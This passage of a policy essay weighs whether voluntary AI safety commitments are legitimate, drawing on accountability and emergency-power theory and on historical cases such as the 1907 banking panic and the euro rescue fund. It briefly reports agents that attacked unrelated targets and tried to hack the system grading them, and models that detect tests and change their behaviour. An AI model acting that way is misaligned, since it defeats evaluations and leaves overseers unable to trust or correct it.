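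People often use "accountable" as praise, to mean little more than open or responsible. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism by which somebody can hold an actor to account. A company can be open and responsible without being subject to any such mechanism.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough to make a company accountable in this sense, because it does not oblige the company to answer anyone's questions.

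Under this definition of accountability, an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, and the consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity. METR's arrangement with Anthropic can therefore count as accountability, since METR can question staff and publish a critical judgment that would damage the company's reputation. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, and it would have the most reason to do so when METR's findings were worst.

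The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom raises a more basic problem. For Pettit, people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power to interfere in their lives, whether or not that person uses it. He calls this domination. Prospect's *Just freedom* explains it with Pettit's example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing, but she is unfree in Pettit's sense because he could.

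On this theory, a frontier developer with an excellent safety record may still dominate the people exposed to its models, because they have no effective way to contest its decisions. A right to challenge those decisions before an independent body would change this, whereas better intentions inside the company would not.

Some philosophers doubt that a right to challenge rules is enough. *Two Spheres of Domination* argues that people must also help determine what counts as arbitrary interference. For AI, this would mean giving the public a part in setting the danger thresholds as well as a procedure for complaining about them.

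Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody can meet Pettit's ideal of freedom from domination, because a people strong enough to resist its government would also be strong enough to dominate any individual. If Simpson is right, moving decisions about AI from companies to a government would not end domination, but it could reduce it, since citizens can vote a government out and challenge it in court.

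### The standards applied to a withheld model

The standards give quite different results for OpenAI's decisions to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI needed almost no authority to withhold the first model, because it had no duty to sell it and customers could keep using other products. Withholding the model was probably more beneficial than releasing it, and the decision fits the integrity condition because OpenAI followed its own release standard at some commercial cost. Neither the public nor any independent forum took part in the decision, but that matters little when a company chooses not to expose people to something.

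OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public two months later. The company decided how reliable the model had to be, tested it against that standard and judged the result. Even if outside testers examined the model, no US federal agency had to approve the release, and people who thought the standard was too low had no procedure for contesting it. In Europe, the AI Office could at least have intervened.

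OpenAI may well have been right both to delay the release and to go ahead with it later. But the release needed more justification than the delay, and it had little more outside participation. The conditions under which a company starts again matter more for legitimacy than the moment it stops, though commentary on voluntary measures tends to concentrate on the stopping.

### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

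In April 2026 Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute applied a set of standards like these to voluntary commitments and five other arrangements. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used six criteria:

- **Legitimacy:** the arrangement gives public reasons that the people subject to its decisions could reasonably accept.
- **Accountability:** an independent forum receives information, can demand justification and has shown that it can impose consequences, following Bovens.
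- **Corrigibility:** outside bodies have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** affected people can effectively challenge decisions, following Pettit.
- **Subsidiarity:** authority lies at the lowest level at which it can work effectively.
- **Institutional resilience:** the arrangement has backups, so that one failure does not bring it down.

Rost rated each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on every criterion. "Strained" means an arrangement partly meets the requirement but has faults it cannot fix without reform. "Failing" means it does not meet the core requirement and has no working mechanism for doing so.

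| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
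| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Voluntary commitments did worst, with four failing ratings and two strained ones. Rost examined the 2023 White House pledge, the Seoul commitments and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commitments failed on legitimacy because the companies defined the risks, chose the tests and interpreted the results without democratic authorization. They failed on accountability because no outside body could demand justification or impose consequences when a company weakened its policy. Affected people could not contest releases.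 If a company's internal safety work collapsed, nobody outside could take it over, and competition gave every company a reason to spend less on safety.

Corrigibility was no worse than strained, because companies do sometimes delay or restrict their own models. Rost objected on subsidiarity that companies apply the same policy everywhere, whatever local governments prefer, though California's law had begun to establish some public authority.

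Rost calls the underlying problem "self-referential opacity", meaning that the company under scrutiny also designs, runs and interprets the scrutiny. More disclosure would not solve this by itself. If a court cannot inspect sentencing software because it is a trade secret, a law forcing the owner to disclose it would largely restore oversight. But an AI company could publish every test and still be the only one with authority to act on the results.

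The study has important limits. Rost was the only rater, had also developed the framework, and disclosed leading an organization that studies this kind of governance. Another rater might well change some of the ratings. Rost concedes that corrigibility could be rated "failing", since no outside institution could compel a company to withdraw a model, and that subsidiarity may not apply to private arrangements at all. The corrigibility ratings also look inconsistent. The UK institute fails because it cannot stop a release, while the companies are rated higher because they can stop themselves, even though outside control is lacking in both cases.

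The comparison also cannot separate weak design from the capability of the AI systems. Voluntary commitments combine the weakest institutions in the sample with the most capable models, so either could explain the poor result. Without them, little remains of the pattern in which governance gets worse as AI gets more capable. The number of strained or failing ratings is three for sentencing, one for the FDA, three for the EU and four for the UK institute. (Rost leaves nuclear inspections out of this count because they do not govern AI.)

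This uncertainty about the cause affects the choice of remedy more than the verdict on voluntary commitments. If the cause is design, a statute should help a lot. The FDA, which can order recalls, had the best ratings in the sample. If the cause is capability, regulators will struggle too, because current models can often detect tests and change their behavior. Rost thinks corrigibility and resilience respond better to good design, while legitimacy and non-domination will be harder to repair. The study presents both ideas as hypotheses.

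Two of the failing ratings need qualification because of the measures of late 2026. METR's continuous access and freedom to publish, which began six months after the study, might raise Anthropic's accountability rating to "strained". On legitimacy, Rost reserves "failing" for arrangements that exercise "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorization. That description fits a company that sets the level of danger for everyone, but it fits poorly when a company decides to postpone its own training run.

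### People outside the signatories' countries

A vote in Congress would not settle whether the companies' rules are legitimate, because many of the people at risk live outside the United States. An engineered virus or an AI system spreading through computer networks would cross borders. Someone in Nigeria or Brazil cannot vote for the president who signed the Accord or influence the boards of the six companies.

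Political theorists knew long before AI that a decision can be legitimate in the country that makes it and still harm people elsewhere who had no say in it. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France. He concludes that the people who govern and the people who live with the results are increasingly different groups.

Buchanan and Keohane think democracy as it now works has a deep flaw, because governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners. Since democracies are often rich and powerful, requiring only their consent could favor arrangements that hurt the world's poorest people. A strict US law on frontier AI would address the complaint that Americans had no say, but it would not address the disregard for foreigners.

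The wider international pledges only partly help. The Seoul commitments cover companies from several regions, but each company seeks advice on thresholds from its home government, so countries without a frontier developer have no advisory role.

Foreigners benefit when a company restrains itself, because a delay that lowers the risk in California also lowers it in Lagos. They may also lose if the delay holds back a medicine or a useful tool. The company weighs their interests without hearing from them, and it has more reason to listen to investors, customers and its own government.

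As a partial remedy, Buchanan and Keohane propose that institutions justify their main decisions publicly, to everyone and not only to their members, and that independent groups in many countries be able to check and criticize those justifications. METR's right to publish its assessments partly serves this purpose, since readers anywhere can use them. But Buchanan and Keohane expect legislatures to impose the sanctions, so people in countries with no power over a developer would still depend on foreign lawmakers to act on the findings.

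## Can an emergency justify acting before the law does?

Legislatures have the public mandate that AI companies lack, but they work slowly. Supporters of voluntary measures argue that a disaster could come before a law does, and that companies should therefore act first. This is an argument from emergency, and political theorists have disagreed since the seventeenth century about what an emergency permits.

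### The argument from speed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared American political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Within four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass one law. Amodei still proposed legislation, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

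After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei added a role for voluntary action. Laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, he wrote in September, so companies should work together on standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", in a passage that The Indian Express quotes. The argument has four steps:

1. A severe danger is near.
2. Legislation will probably come too late to prevent it.
3. Companies can adopt useful restraints now.
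4. Companies should therefore adopt them while legislators work on a law.

The evidence for the first step is a real incident and a forecast based on it. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system that graded them. The forecast of far greater damage within 6 to 12 months assumes that agents become more capable while remaining just as misaligned. Better safety work could prevent that damage, which is the purpose of the plan. Amodei also reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, so the problem is probably not limited to one company.

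The argument can hold even if the forecast is uncertain. If a short delay reduced the chance of $300 billion in damage by just one percentage point, it would prevent $3 billion in damage on average. That might well exceed the cost of the delay.

The third step is harder to establish, since a restraint can be quick to adopt and still do little. Even if all the steps hold, they establish only that companies should act, and leave open who decides whether they have done enough.

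### Rough commitments, revised often

Another argument for acting early depends on how little anyone knows. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should adopt imperfect safety commitments and keep improving them, much as they release and improve products. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core. In 2024 nobody could do the same for AI-assisted weapons, because there were no models that clearly posed the danger, no past cases and no statistics. Such evidence might become available only once the danger had arrived. Karnofsky thought that risk management for AI could take decades to mature. Rough commitments offered a way to start learning without halting AI development until then, which seemed unrealistic,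 or leaving it unrestricted, which seemed reckless.

Karnofsky therefore asked critics to focus less on a commitment's rigor and more on how often the company revised it, and whether the company listed open questions and eventually resolved them. That is a reasonable standard for a first attempt, but by late 2026 researchers had real incidents to study, so vagueness was harder to excuse.

The comparison with products also breaks down because companies get less feedback when a danger threshold is too high. Customers complain or leave when a product is faulty, so the company learns quickly, but people exposed to the risk from a high threshold may notice nothing until something goes badly wrong. A company that revises its own threshold will hear much more from engineers and salespeople who find it too strict than from the people at risk. Outside review of each revision would help correct this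 imbalance.

### How much time do voluntary measures save?

The Accord came two to three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The table compares this with how long two statutes took after being formally proposed.

| Instrument | Starting point | Signed or adopted | First duties apply | Time to signature or adoption | Time to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | September 29, 2026 | Internal teams and external auditors due by December 31, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | 5 to 6 months |
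| California SB 53 | Introduced January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Almost 9 months | Almost 12 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposed April 21, 2021 | May 21, 2024 | August 2, 2025 | 37 months | 51 months |

The voluntary route was about six months faster than California and almost three years faster than the European Union. Six months matters a great deal if Amodei's forecast is right, because the period of danger he describes runs from March to September 2027. If a legislature had introduced a bill on September 12, 2026, the day he published the essay, and moved as fast as California did, the bill would have been signed in early June 2027 and taken effect in early September, just as that period ended.

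The comparison favors the Accord in some ways. The Accord drew on commitments that companies had been making since July 2023, and it took more than three years if counted from then. The statutes had a longer history too. California's legislature had passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 took almost 20 months if counted from the introduction of that bill. The laws also achieved more, and a one-page promise without penalties is much easier to agree on than a statute. European legislators used some of their three years to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked.

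Legislatures can move faster when they feel threatened. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But laws passed this quickly often get little debate, and their emergency provisions can become part of ordinary law without further scrutiny. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) describes this as a recurring danger. A voluntary measure that gives legislators a few months to think may therefore lead to a better law than one passed in a panic.

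### What theorists say about emergency power

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that a legislature cannot foresee everything and may be too slow to meet an urgent need. He therefore allowed the executive a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. He gave rulers the benefit of the doubt. People who thought a ruler had abused the prerogative had no judge to appeal to, and their only remedy was revolution.

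Gross, a law professor writing after September 11 about violent crises, wanted a stronger check. He thought that governments facing a catastrophe will do whatever they think necessary, whatever the law says. If the law makes no exceptions, officials will break it and deny doing so. If it bends to allow emergency measures, the exceptions tend to outlast the crisis. Gross proposed an "extra-legal measures" model instead:

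1. The law stays as it is, including its absolute prohibitions.
2. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, at personal risk.
3. The official openly admits what happened and explains why.
4. The public, directly or through its representatives, then approves or rejects the act.

An official whose act the public rejects may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. If the public approves, the legislature can protect the official from those consequences.

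One of Gross's examples is George Little, an American naval captain who seized a Danish-flagged ship sailing from a French port. Little was following President John Adams's orders, but Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to French ports. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little liable for damages. Congress, which thought his act excusable, later repaid him from the Treasury, but the seizure remained illegal.

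Locke considers an act legitimate simply because it serves the public good. Gross treats whether an act would work in a crisis and whether it would be right as separate questions. In his model, an official can do what the crisis requires and still have done wrong, and only the public can decide what happens afterward.

One objection is that officials who are allowed to break the law in an emergency will see emergencies everywhere. Gross replies that most officials are reluctant to act illegally, that they will have to give public reasons, and that they cannot be sure of forgiveness. His reply depends on the public being willing to refuse forgiveness, because the risk doesn't restrain officials who can count on being forgiven. But Gross himself observes that governments usually enjoy strong support in a crisis, and that the US government now pays almost automatically when courts award damages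 against its officials.

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects acting outside the law at all. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that governments can respond to emergencies through law if legislatures and courts design procedures that suit the danger and still let people contest what officials do. He also warns of legal "grey holes", in which a person has some procedural rights but too few to restrain the government. He considers these worse in one respect than having no law, because they make unchecked power look lawful. A safety audit could have a similar effect if the auditor had no power to publish or to stop anything.

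*The Ethics of Emergency*, a chapter on terrorism and the rule of law, opens with Machiavelli's warning that disregarding the laws for good purposes sets a precedent for disregarding them for bad ones. It also quotes him as wanting a republic to have "a remedy for every emergency and fixed rules for applying it".

All of these writers have in mind a state with one government that can be blamed. Jonathan White's *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) instead describes how leaders and officials in the European Union defended departures from normal procedure as the only possible response to urgent threats. Authority was spread among several institutions and much of the coordination was informal, so it was hard to say who had decided that there was an emergency or who could declare it over. The six companies and the president who agreed on the Accord are more like this arrangement than like Locke's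 single ruler.

### Five tests for an emergency measure

Taken together, these theories suggest five questions to ask about any measure that its makers defend as an emergency step:

1. **Disclosure:** did the people responsible say openly what they did and why? Thomas Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but Gross notes that he admitted it in a private letter. That would not be enough.
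2. **Necessity:** was the danger serious, and was there no ordinary way to deal with it in time? Locke asked only whether an act served the public good. Jefferson also required an extreme case.
3. **Challenge:** could the people affected contest the measure before someone independent? This is Dyzenhaus's main concern. Captain Little's case meets the test, because a court heard the claim against him.
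4. **Time limit:** did the measure have an end date, or a condition that would end it? Gross's examples of powers that outlived their crises show why this matters, and so does White's account of emergencies that nobody clearly ends.
5. **Ratification:** did a legislature later approve or reject the measure? Both Jefferson and Gross make this the decisive condition.

This list combines tests from several authors, none of whom proposes all five or designed them for companies. The authors would also weigh the tests differently. Gross thinks later approval can excuse an illegal act, whereas Dyzenhaus would insist on lawful procedures from the start.

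### When the actor is a company

A company that delays a model usually breaks no law and takes away nobody's legal rights, so it has much less to excuse than a government that detains people without trial. But Gross relies on the threat of prosecution to restrain officials who break the law in an emergency. A company that acts lawfully does not face that threat, even if the public disapproves, and has no particular reason to ask a legislature for approval.

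This also changes what happens when a legislature does nothing. In Gross's model, officials remain liable unless the public approves what they did. But a voluntary measure such as the Accord continues even if the legislature never discusses it, on the terms the companies chose and for as long as they want to keep it.

Agreements among competitors are closer to the cases Gross had in mind, because a pact to slow down might break antitrust law. By November, lawyers were advising AI companies on the problem (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Amodei said that such coordination would need government support, rather than proposing to break the law and ask for forgiveness. This is the more cautious course and the one Dyzenhaus would prefer.

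Companies also lack the standing of a public official. Jefferson compared an official who exceeds the law to a guardian who makes an unauthorized deal on a child's behalf and must later admit that the child may disown it. A guardian has a recognized duty to look after the child's interests, but a chief executive's legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders. The public also cannot vote a chief executive out.

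Unlike a government facing an invasion, frontier developers helped create the danger. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field, even if its example also encourages rivals to be more careful. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity as an excuse for breaking an obligation if it contributed to the emergency.

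Because AI companies help create the danger, they have a stronger duty to hold back but a weaker claim to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Finally, a company may profit from declaring an emergency. Warnings about a product's power can advertise it, and rules drafted in a hurry may suit the companies that helped to draft them. Governments have a similar incentive, since they gain power in emergencies. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check the evidence for the danger before they accept the remedy.

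The Accord's intended duration fits the emergency model poorly. President Trump likened the Accord to a constitution, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A constitution is meant to last, whereas an emergency measure should end or become law.

### Should Amodei decide the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere about the danger, but does not think sincerity qualifies him to set the pace. Karpf argues that good intentions give way to commercial ambitions, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, all the September proposals benefited Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way.

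Karpf argues that without government enforcement, industry captures the people who are supposed to monitor it. The main example is the embedded evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fraction of that for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

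Karpf also questions the idea that there is no law to apply. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. If so, enforcing existing law is a third option besides voluntary restraint now and a new statute later. But enforcement mostly comes after harm, so it may do little to prevent a first catastrophe.

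The claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic goes too far, since delays cost the company revenue and METR can publish findings that embarrass it. But Karpf's main point is that Anthropic decides for itself how much to give up, which would be true even if every measure hurt the company.

Defenders of Amodei can reply that a company's interests do not excuse it from acting on a danger it has seen. Suppose a chemical company discovers a leak at its plant, and shutting the plant would raise the price of the chemicals it has in stock. It should still shut the plant, but the possible profit gives inspectors a reason to check that the leak was real. Alberto took a similar approach to the September essay. Some readers saw the essay as marketing before a share sale and others as far too weak, but Alberto took Amodei's concerns at face value because the plan could be examined for flaws without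 settling his motives.

Both positions can be right. Anthropic should slow down if it believes its own forecast, and someone else should decide whether it has slowed down enough. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that society must have a say in how AI is used and that pacing would give people more time to deliberate.

By that reasoning, emergency measures are easiest to justify when they leave later decisions open. Delaying training, for example, leaves a legislature with all the choices it had before. A standard that companies write during the emergency may narrow those choices, because legislators often start from existing text, as three states did when they required safety frameworks.

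The way companies describe the emergency can also narrow the choices people consider. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and offers pacing as the realistic option. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar replied to Amodei's second essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." A ban may be unwise or impossible to enforce, but voters and their representatives are entitled to consider it, and companies should not decide the matter for them by setting the timetable.

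### A danger foreseen for years

Emergencies are usually sudden, but people in the industry had expected this one. Amodei says he began working on AI risks in 2016, and the 2023 White House pledge already covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Locke excused action without law because legislators cannot foresee everything, but after a decade of warnings, the lack of a federal law looks more like neglect than a lack of foresight.

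Amodei answers in the June essay that people foresaw the danger but not its form. Regulators often lack the information they need, and a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed law passed in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices, and planned to use the disclosures to design stricter laws.

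This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early, but a weaker one against standby powers. A legislature could have authorized an agency to test frontier models and stop dangerous ones, and left the agency to define the thresholds as knowledge improved. In 2023 and 2024, under the same uncertainty, companies were committing to what they would do if a dangerous capability appeared, so a legislature could have decided this in advance too.

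Past neglect does not remove the duty to act now. A town that failed to build a levee should still fill sandbags when the river rises, because most of the people who would drown are not the ones who failed to build it. But a company that lobbied against AI legislation is in a poor position to complain that there is none. Companies that supported earlier legislation have a stronger excuse for acting without it.

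The justification also depends on whether officials were slow to make a law or refused to make one. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Trump's rejection of a slowdown were decisions by elected leaders. A company can still restrain itself after such a refusal, since neither leader prohibited caution. A private rule that binds other companies is harder to justify when elected officials have considered and rejected a public one.

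The excuse also weakens with time. If Congress moved as fast as California did, a federal law begun in September 2026 would be ready by June 2027. After that date, companies that still defend their own rules as a temporary substitute for law will need a reason other than the slowness of legislation.

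## How did emergency instruments outside the legal framework fare in financial crises?

The argument from speed is strongest in financial crises, because a bank or government that runs out of cash can fail within days. American banks issued their own substitutes for cash in a series of panics that ended in 1907. In 2010, euro area governments set up a company in Luxembourg to lend to member states that could no longer borrow at affordable interest rates. Permanent public institutions later took over both roles.

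### Private money in the American panics

The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1913. Banks held about 15% of their deposits in cash on average, by one banker's estimate. When frightened depositors all asked for their money, the banks could not pay everyone, and no public institution stood ready to lend them the difference.

City banks did belong to clearing houses, associations whose clerks met every day to settle the checks that customers had drawn on one another's banks. Timberlake (2014), in *Clearing House Currency*, describes how the associations turned this routine into emergency lending:

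1. A bank that was short of cash applied to the clearing house's loan committee.
2. If the committee judged the bank sound, the bank pledged assets worth 133% of what it wanted to borrow, such as its customers' short-term debts.
3. The clearing house gave it loan certificates, usually in units of $5,000 and $10,000, and charged interest of about 6% a year.
4. The bank used the certificates instead of cash to pay other members.
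5. When its own borrowers repaid their loans, it redeemed the certificates.

For example, a bank that borrowed $300,000 for two months would pledge about $400,000 in assets and pay $3,000 in interest. It could then keep for its depositors the $300,000 in cash that it would otherwise have paid to other banks. If the bank failed and the pledged assets did not cover the debt, the other members shared the loss.

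The largest use of clearing house certificates came in the panic of 1907. The Knickerbocker Trust, a big New York deposit-taker, closed on October 22 after a run. Four days later the New York Clearing House began issuing certificates, eventually about $101 million worth.

Elsewhere, banks went further and gave the public small-denomination notes for everyday use. Many were cashier's checks stamped "payable only at the clearing house". Employers paid wages with them, and shops accepted them. Even Willacoochee, Georgia, which had only one bank, acquired a clearing house. The Harvard economist A. Piatt Andrew estimated that cash substitutes nationwide totaled more than $500 million.

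### Why the authorities tolerated the certificates

Federal law allowed national banks to issue notes only against government bonds, and a 10% tax was meant to stop anyone else from issuing notes. The clearing houses' large certificates were easier to defend because they circulated only among banks that had agreed to accept them. The small notes looked much more like private money. The clearing houses in New York, Boston and Philadelphia, some of the most reputable, did not issue them to the public.

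A. Barton Hepburn, a banker and former comptroller of the currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, thought that every emergency instrument except the large certificates was illegal. But he wrote of the panic of 1893 that the government "wisely forbore to prosecute", because the notes had kept businesses running and helped bring the harvest to market. He added that nobody had lost money on them. James Eckels, comptroller during that panic, called the notes "due bills", and a court ruled that the certificates were not money.

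Officials also had a practical reason not to prosecute the banks during the panic, because doing so would have destroyed the only available substitute for cash. Tallman and Moen (2007), in *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort*, consider the certificates the only quick way to add such a substitute in 1907.

Much of the praise came from bankers and left out some of the costs. The banks combined the certificates with a suspension of cash payments, so depositors could not freely withdraw money that was legally theirs. Hepburn may have been right that every note was redeemed in full, but workers and others who needed cash in November 1907 had to buy it with certified checks, at a premium that reached about 4% in New York.

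Historians also disagree about how well the clearing houses performed. Timberlake, an economist who favored private money, thinks they worked remarkably well and could have lasted. He blames laws that forced banks to hold reserves they were forbidden to use, and thinks Congress should have repealed them. Moen and Tallman (2013) are more skeptical in *Close but not a Central Bank*. The New York Clearing House could not add money to the system until member banks chose to borrow. In 1907 the work fell largely to six big New York banks, which Tallman and Moen say acted as lenders of last resort although no statute gave them that task.

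### How Congress replaced them

Clearing houses began issuing emergency certificates before the Civil War, and Congress let them continue for about half a century. Moen and Tallman (1999), in *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank*, point out that output fell less in the crisis of 1907 than in earlier ones. But this time the runs struck trust companies, which competed with the banks but were lightly regulated and did not belong to the clearing house. The clearing house knew too little about the trusts to lend to them quickly. New York's bankers concluded that firms beyond their control could bring them down, and became more willing to support a central bank.

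The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of May 1908 was a stopgap while a commission studied permanent reform. It allowed groups of banks to form associations and issue emergency notes with the Treasury's approval, an arrangement that *The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908* describes as using machinery the clearing houses had improvised. The Act taxed the notes at a yearly rate of 5% in the first month and raised the rate each month until it reached 10%, which gave banks a reason to withdraw them promptly.

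The Federal Reserve Act followed in December 1913. It created regional reserve banks, owned by their member banks and overseen by a board that the president appointed. The new banks had not yet opened when the First World War broke out in August 1914. Foreign investors sold American assets and took gold out of the country, and cash drained from New York to the interior. New York banks used the legal emergency notes alongside the old certificates and kept paying one another. *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914* finds that the outcome was much milder than in five earlier panics.

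That is some evidence that the legal version worked better than the improvised one. The comparison is rough, because the two crises had different causes and the New York Stock Exchange closed for months in 1914, which slowed the selling.

### The certificates and the five tests

The best argument for the certificates is that they were necessary. Banks had no central bank to turn to, and a bank facing a run could not wait for Congress. That argument was much stronger in the first panic than in 1907, when legislators had already seen the same failure several times.

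The record on disclosure is mixed. The certificates were public knowledge, and bankers and economists debated them openly. But during a panic the clearing houses stopped publishing figures on individual banks, so that depositors could not single out the weak ones. This secrecy helped calm the panic, but it also meant that the public had to trust a committee of bankers to decide which of their colleagues' banks were sound.

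People who objected had little chance to contest the measure. A court did consider what the certificates were in law, but a depositor who needed cash that week could not wait for a ruling. The loan committee answered only to the association's members, and a trust company outside the association had no right to its help.

No statute set a time limit on the certificates, but the 6% interest gave banks a reason to retire them once cash had returned. New York retired its last certificates from the panic by the spring of 1908. The practice itself had no time limit, and it resumed in the next crisis.

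Congress ratified the technique very late but thoroughly. It made the technique legal, then moved control from private committees to a partly public institution. Until then, the banks had relied on officials' decisions not to prosecute, a much weaker form of forgiveness than the open approval in Gross's model.

### A company in Luxembourg

In the spring of 2010 Greece was close to default, and investors were starting to doubt other euro countries. On May 9 finance ministers agreed on a rescue system for the euro area. Its largest part was the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). The ministers established it on June 7 as a limited liability company under Luxembourg law, according to the official statement that Grahnlaw (2010) reproduced.

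The company began with €31,000 in capital and had a single director for its first weeks. According to the ESM's own history, Luxembourg offered to host it because Luxembourg could decide quickly, while other countries might have faced long parliamentary debates. The ESM is the permanent institution that later took over the company's work.

The European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a company owned by euro-area governments, sold bonds guaranteed by those governments and lent the proceeds to countries in financial trouble. It was meant to be able to lend up to €440 billion, and a separate fund backed by the EU's budget could lend another €60 billion, according to CVCE, an archive on European integration.

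The EFSF could not lend the full €440 billion that governments had first guaranteed, because investors required guarantees larger than the loans. In June 2011 ministers agreed to raise the guarantees to €780 billion so that the fund could lend the full amount, according to Agence Europe's *European rescue fund* (2011).

### Why governments went outside the EU's institutions

The EU can act only where its treaties give it power, and they gave it no specific power to create a rescue fund of this kind. One article allowed it to help a member state hit by natural disasters or exceptional events beyond that state's control. Ministers used that article for the €60 billion fund, but the EU's budget was far too small to support the rest. Under another article, the "no bail-out clause", neither the EU nor a member state is liable for another state's debts.

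Changing the EU treaties requires the agreement of every member state and usually takes years, but governments could set up a company within weeks and back it with their own money. Villar Burke, a European Commission official, describes each of the rescue instruments as a response to a particular problem, shaped by what was feasible at the time.

### Parliaments and the German court

The company was private only in form, since its shareholders were the euro countries (Irish Statute Book, *EFSF Framework Agreement*). Their guarantees put taxpayers' money at risk, so governments needed authority from their parliaments. Ireland's finance minister signed the agreement on June 10, 2010, and the Irish act implementing it is dated July 3 (Law Reform Commission, 2010).

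These votes gave parliaments real power, at least formally. In October 2011 Slovakia's parliament rejected the larger EFSF, and the government fell. Two days later, after the main parties had agreed on an early election, the same parliament approved it. The episode can be read as evidence for or against parliaments' power, since a small country's legislature could block a plan that every other euro country had accepted, but it reversed its decision under heavy pressure.

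In Germany, which gave the largest guarantee, opponents took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court. In September 2011 the court rejected their complaints but held that parliament must keep control of the budget, and that the government needed the consent of its budget committee before giving guarantees. The government wanted a panel of nine legislators to approve urgent or confidential decisions. In February 2012 the court ruled that in most cases this violated other members' rights, and allowed the panel to decide only on certain bond purchases that had to remain secret.

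The court accepted that a crisis called for speed, but it examined how quickly each decision had to be made. This approach is close to the lawful emergency procedure that Dyzenhaus recommends.

### From company to treaty

The EFSF was temporary. According to CEP's *Reform of the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF)* (2011), the support system was to expire on June 30, 2013. By the end of 2010, government leaders had decided that they needed a permanent one.

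In March 2011, EU leaders adopted a short amendment to the EU treaties confirming that euro countries may establish a stability mechanism if it is indispensable to the euro area's stability and any loans come with strict conditions. On February 2, 2012, the euro countries signed a separate treaty creating the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which opened on October 8 of that year, according to Lexgo's *European Stability Mechanism (ESM)*.

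The ESM is an international institution with its own capital. According to the ESM, its members agreed to pay in €80 billion and provide up to €620 billion more if called upon, whereas the EFSF had only guarantees. Before Germany could ratify the treaty, the Constitutional Court required assurances that the country's liability would not exceed €190 billion without the approval of Germany's representative, and that secrecy rules would not prevent parliament from being informed.

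### What the EU court held in Pringle

Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, argued that the ESM was a way around the EU treaties. Ireland's Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's highest court, where all 27 judges heard it. In the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012), they rejected his arguments on every point:

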